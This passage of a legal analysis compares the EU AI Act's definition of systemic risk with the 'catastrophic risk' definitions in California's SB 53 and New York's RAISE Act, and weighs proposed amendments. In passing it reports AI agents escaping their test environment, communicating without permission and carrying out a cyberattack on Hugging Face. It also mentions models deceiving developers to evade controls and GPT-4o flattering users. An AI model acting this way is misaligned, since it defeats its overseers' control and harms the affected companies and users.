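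The best reading of the present Act separates capability from propagation as far as the text allows. Capability should normally decide whether a provider enters the class, as the Guidelines say, with an exception only for features of the model itself. Propagation should matter when the provider assesses particular dangers under Article 55. The company with 50 customers would have to do that assessment, but it could still conclude that some risk cannot spread. This doesn't fully answer Hacker and colleagues, because Article 52(2) refers to systemic risks and not just to capabilities. But it keeps the most dangerous model on the market under supervision even if its provider restricts access.

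Carey expected the Commission to revise the threshold often because training computation was growing quickly. The Commission had not done so by November 2026, when the EU AI Act website's page *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* still gave the text of Article 51 that lawmakers adopted in 2024. Press coverage of the Mythos talks dealt with access and safeguards. It did not cover any designation or any attempt by Anthropic to contest its classification, so it offers no precedent for the company with 50 customers.

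## Definitions without a propagation requirement: California, New York and proposed EU changes

California and New York regulate the most advanced models without requiring that harm can spread. Both states define *catastrophic risk* by how many people a single incident could kill or seriously injure, or how much property it could destroy. A nerve agent released in one building can easily be a catastrophic risk, though it fits the EU's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) badly because that definition requires that harm can be propagated at scale across the value chain. The state definitions don't cover the spread of millions of abusive pictures, because they count only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

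### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that meets all of these conditions:

- A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
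- More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property would exceed $1 billion.
- The harm would arise from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit certain acts without meaningful human oversight. These acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

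The definition excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a general AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving the model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller companies but acknowledged in the bill's findings that less advanced models might also pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

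New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition only after amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor agreed on a compromise, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word and applies from 1 January 2027. Under this definition, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

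Earlier versions of the California and New York bills required more victims but allowed more harms to be added together. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the California draft, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the New York bill before the amendments.

| Version | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Which harms count together |
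|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| RAISE Act before amendment | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No stated limit |
| Both laws, final text | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "single incident" |

Suppose someone uses a model to prepare five poisonings, months apart, that each seriously injure 30 people. The Californian draft would have covered this harm, because it counted all 150 victims of the scheme together. Under the final text, each poisoning is probably a separate incident with too few victims to meet the threshold. However, a single poisoning with 60 victims meets the final threshold but would not have met the draft's.

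The amendments also removed a defence for New York developers. Under the original bill, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if, among other things, that person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. A developer could have argued that a biological attack is never a probable consequence of selling a chatbot. Now the model only has to contribute materially to the harm.

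Less depends on the definition of risk in California and New York than in the EU. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's original RAISE bill would also have forbidden them to release a model that creates an unreasonable risk, but the final act does not. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far below the EU's maximum for a company of that size, so uncertainty about a definition costs providers more in Europe.

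### The four cases under the American definition

Because the final definitions match, each case has the same result in both states. The results in the table are for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Case | Is the conduct on the list? | Could one incident do enough damage? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | No | Unlikely | No |
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes, if the help is expert-level | Yes | Yes |
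| GPT-4o's flattery | No | No, the harm arises in separate conversations | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Not in July 2026, but a similar attack could | Probably |

The Grok images fall outside the definition, however many there were, mainly because the listed conduct does not include making sexualised pictures of people. If a user blackmailed a woman with such a picture, that would be extortion by the user, not by the model.

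The definition best fits someone who misuses a model to carry out a biological attack. One person with one account is enough, and the weapon need not be contagious. The number of users still matters indirectly, because the risk must be "material". A slight chance of helping an attacker may be material for a model with a billion users but not for one with a thousand, though neither state sets a minimum probability.

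The exclusion for public information resembles the EU's specificity requirement but uses a different comparison. Under the level reading of Article 3(65), a frontier model has to increase the danger over less advanced models. In California and New York, the comparison is with textbooks, websites and other non-model sources. A developer can't defend itself by showing that a rival's model gives the same help, so the risk still counts after a dangerous capability has become common among frontier models. The exclusion also doesn't cover everything a model does with public facts. For example, if a novice describes a failed experiment and the model works out which step went wrong, no textbook contains that answer in a similar form.

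In the Hugging Face breach, agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, which is conduct the definition lists. The known damage was far below $1 billion, but the definition concerns risk, and a developer whose agents have broken into a company that distributes software can foresee greater damage. If a single act of tampering corrupted a model and cost each of 5,000 companies $250,000, the total would be $1.25 billion.

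The model also need not have reached the market. Developers must consider risks from internal use, including those from a model that gets around oversight. Large developers in California must send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The EU Act is much harder to apply to a model that is never released.

However, the American rules are narrower than the EU's Code of Practice for incidents that have already happened. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or actual catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and communicated without permission, but whether they used "deceptive techniques"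 is debatable. If they did, and if OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, when it linked them to the breach, its report to California was due by 4 August. Under New York's 72-hour limit, the report would have been due by 23 July, had the law applied.

New York's original bill would have avoided that debate because it covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

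### Why small harms do not add up

The threshold for victims is more than 50 in a single incident, so a thousand incidents with 50 victims each would not meet the definition, even though they would harm 50,000 people. Deaths and property damage also count separately, so a cyberattack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds.

Suppose, for example, that 200 users had died after the flattering ChatGPT update encouraged them to stop taking necessary medicine. Each death would have followed from a different conversation. Even if the update's release counted as a single incident, because one decision by OpenAI exposed all the users, the deaths would not meet the definition. The incident must involve a *model* doing something on the list, and flattery is not on it.

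Without some limit on adding harms together, almost any popular product could count as catastrophic. For example, a chatbot with 500 million users that contributed to one serious injury a year for every five million users would contribute to 100 injuries a year. The words "scheme, or course of conduct" in the Californian draft were a sensible compromise, because they would have allowed one attacker's planned acts to be added together, but not unrelated accidents.

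The final wording is also less precise than its numbers make it look, because it doesn't define "incident". If 700 agents attack 300 companies over three days, a developer could count one incident or 300, and the count could decide whether the damage from a single incident exceeds $1 billion. The dispute here is about where one event ends, unlike the dispute over "propagated", which is about what spreads.

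### Rewriting the European definition

Hacker and colleagues propose changing most of Article 3(65) but keeping the propagation requirement. They would remove the tie to the most advanced models and the requirement of an impact on the Union market. A systemic risk would then be one with actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, as long as it can propagate at scale across the value chain. Separate thresholds would decide which providers have duties under Article 55. These could depend on training computation, benchmark results, a model's release date or the size of the company. Hacker and colleagues suggest that, until lawmakers act, guidelines or a new recital should explain that a market impact need not be purely economic.

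The change would help most with harms that many models cause. Discrimination, hallucinations and the Grok images could count as systemic without proof that frontier models make them markedly worse. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies openly, without implying that their models are harmless.

Companies would be more certain about whether they have duties, since they can look up their size and estimate their computation. But they would be less certain about what to assess, because removing two of the filters would make the answer depend much more on propagation, and nobody has settled what that means.

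Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for systemic risk: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, irreversibility, and complexity that lets effects cascade. They apply these to the case of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to child murder, and conclude that such a case is not systemic if it remains exceptional. That seems right for one false statement, but it is unclear how the criteria apply to a single attack that kills 500 people in one place. The harm is large and irreversible but doesn't cascade, and a provider's best defence would still be the Act's wording on propagation.

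Deleting "propagated at scale across the value chain" would remove the defence that a harm does not propagate, so a provider would no longer have to ask whether access, a flaw or the damage itself spreads. But "significant impact" would then have to separate systemic risks from ordinary ones, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for it. One court might find an explosion that kills three workers significant by the standards of product safety, while another might find it minor compared with a pandemic. Deletion would also leave little in the definition that is systemic in any usual sense. The specificity requirement would still exclude many harms, but a risk can be specific to frontier models without threatening a system.

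A narrower amendment would keep the present sentence and add a single catastrophic event as an alternative to propagation. For example, the definition could end with "or that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident". Discrimination and shared flaws would still have to meet the propagation requirement, while a nerve agent would qualify because of the number of people it could kill or injure. The article would also clearly cover major accidents, which recital 110 already mentions. If lawmakers kept the specificity requirement, the amendment would not make every industrial accident involving AI a systemic risk.

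Such an amendment would make the EU definition clearer, but it would also bring in the problems of the American ones. Providers would argue about where an incident ends, and an attack with 49 expected victims would not meet the alternative test. Critics could also object that the amendment puts two unrelated ideas under one name, since a poisoning in one building is a disaster but not a systemic one. Lawmakers could call the new category "catastrophic risk" and attach the same duties to it. The arbitrary casualty threshold is harder to defend, but providers could at least plan around it.

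### How much may lawmakers leave open?

The choice between open wording and fixed numbers also affects who makes political decisions. Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, argues that the EU's rules on systemic risk leave too many of these decisions to companies and the Commission, and that EU constitutional law reserves certain choices for the legislature. He traces this limit to *Meroni* (1958), a case about a European authority that had passed public powers to private bodies. In later cases, the Court of Justice reserved for the legislature choices that require weighing conflicting interests in a controversial matter or that lay the basis for serious interference with fundamental rights. For example, the legislature itself must decide when coast guards may restrict the liberty of people they intercept at sea.

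Article 3(65) leaves room for such choices through terms like "public security" and "society as a whole". Estimating whether a toxin could kill 60 people is mostly technical work, but a provider that decides whether its chatbot's answers on immigration damage society is taking a political position, as is the Commission when it accepts or rejects the provider's conclusion.

Palumbo's concern therefore applies most strongly to the version proposed by Hacker and colleagues, which would bring more contested harms within the definition and give providers less guidance on excluding them. Deleting the propagation requirement would have a similar but smaller effect, because the definition would still be tied to frontier capabilities. A casualty threshold largely avoids the problem. It still involves a political judgement, since California's lawmakers chose to count 51 serious injuries in one incident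 but not three million abusive pictures. However, elected representatives made that judgement, and voters can see it in the text.

The constitutional argument may go too far. Companies have long had to interpret broad terms in product law, such as "safe", and courts can correct their interpretations. The Court of Justice has not yet applied its case law on delegation to risk assessments of this kind. But Palumbo's point is sound advice for drafting an amendment. The more kinds of harm a definition includes, the more lawmakers should say about how serious the harm must be.

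### The Omnibus and the next review

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, appears not to have changed the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Its best-known changes are the later dates for high-risk systems and the ban on sexualised images. The proposed passage on systemic risk that Hacker and colleagues discuss concerned who investigates, not the definition.

The Commission can adjust the computing threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, but only Parliament and the Council can rewrite the definition. Article 112 of the Act's 2024 text requires the Commission to report on the whole law by 2 August 2029, three years after enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began, and every four years after that. The Commission must also propose amendments if necessary.

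The American reviews are more frequent. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition of "catastrophic risk" is not included, so the department will review who has duties but not which harms count. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act must publish a yearly report from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the law, including the threshold of 50 people.
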